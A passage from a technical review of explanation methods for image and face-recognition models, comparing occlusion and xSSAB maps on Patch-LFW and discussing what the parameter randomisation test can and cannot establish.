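| xSSAB (gradients) | 8.34 | 12.64 | 5.85 | 4.74 |
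| Random order | 12.96 | 17.01 | 9.25 | 6.73 |

Occlusion did better than xSSAB on all four encoders and for both kinds of error. This is some of the best evidence that occlusion maps of a distance can find the cause of a decision, partly because the group that reports it had also developed xSSAB. Occlusion was slower, taking about 12 seconds for an xFace map, compared with 0.24 seconds for an xSSAB map.

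The result conflicts with the later deletion test by Lu and colleagues, in which xSSAB's dissimilarity maps scored far better than xFace's. The results may differ because xFace's middle-sized squares are almost as wide as the planted ones, which suits this search, while the differences between two real strangers have no such outline. The encoders may also respond to the unnatural edges of the pasted squares, which Huber and colleagues did not test separately. A method that succeeds on Patch-LFW therefore can't necessarily explain an ordinary rejection.

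Patch-LFW also suggests that using the same fill in both inputs is risky. Adding shared squares made the encoders accept around half or more of the strangers as matches. Those squares showed parts of faces, so black squares may have a weaker effect, but the result is still a good reason to keep one of the two images intact.

### What the parameter randomisation test can establish

The parameter randomisation test rules out maps that merely trace edges, but a map can pass it and still highlight the wrong regions or give them the wrong signs. Even a map of random numbers generated from the model's weights would pass perfectly, because changing the weights would produce unrelated numbers.

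Ra-NEM's maps before and after randomising the classifier have an average rank correlation of 0.051. Møller and colleagues count this as a pass and conclude that the method has not learned a shortcut such as outlining the main object. They add that the pass is unsurprising, because Ra-NEM's second network receives only the classifier's internal features, not the picture. Randomising the classifier scrambles those features, so the map should change whether or not the original was right.

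Averages can also hide a failure. Grad-CAM++, a gradient method in the same comparison, had an average correlation of −0.082, which looks like a pass, although its correlation was 0.240 for ResNet50 and −0.485 for VGG16. The VGG16 value means that randomisation partly reversed the map instead of producing an unrelated one. Since signs matter so much in a map of a distance, researchers should report the signed correlation for each model.

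For methods with random masks, the test is informative only if it uses the same masks before and after randomisation. The weighted maps that Meijer and Bos abandoned, for example, would have shown little more than the masks. If the masks stayed the same, such a map would hardly change when the model's weights do, and the method would fail the test. The useless method would pass if the masks were redrawn, because the two maps would then differ by chance.

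The test cannot detect a bad fill either. A trained encoder may place black patches close to the reference, and an encoder with random weights will probably place them elsewhere. The map then changes and passes the test, even if the original map mainly showed how the trained encoder responds to black.
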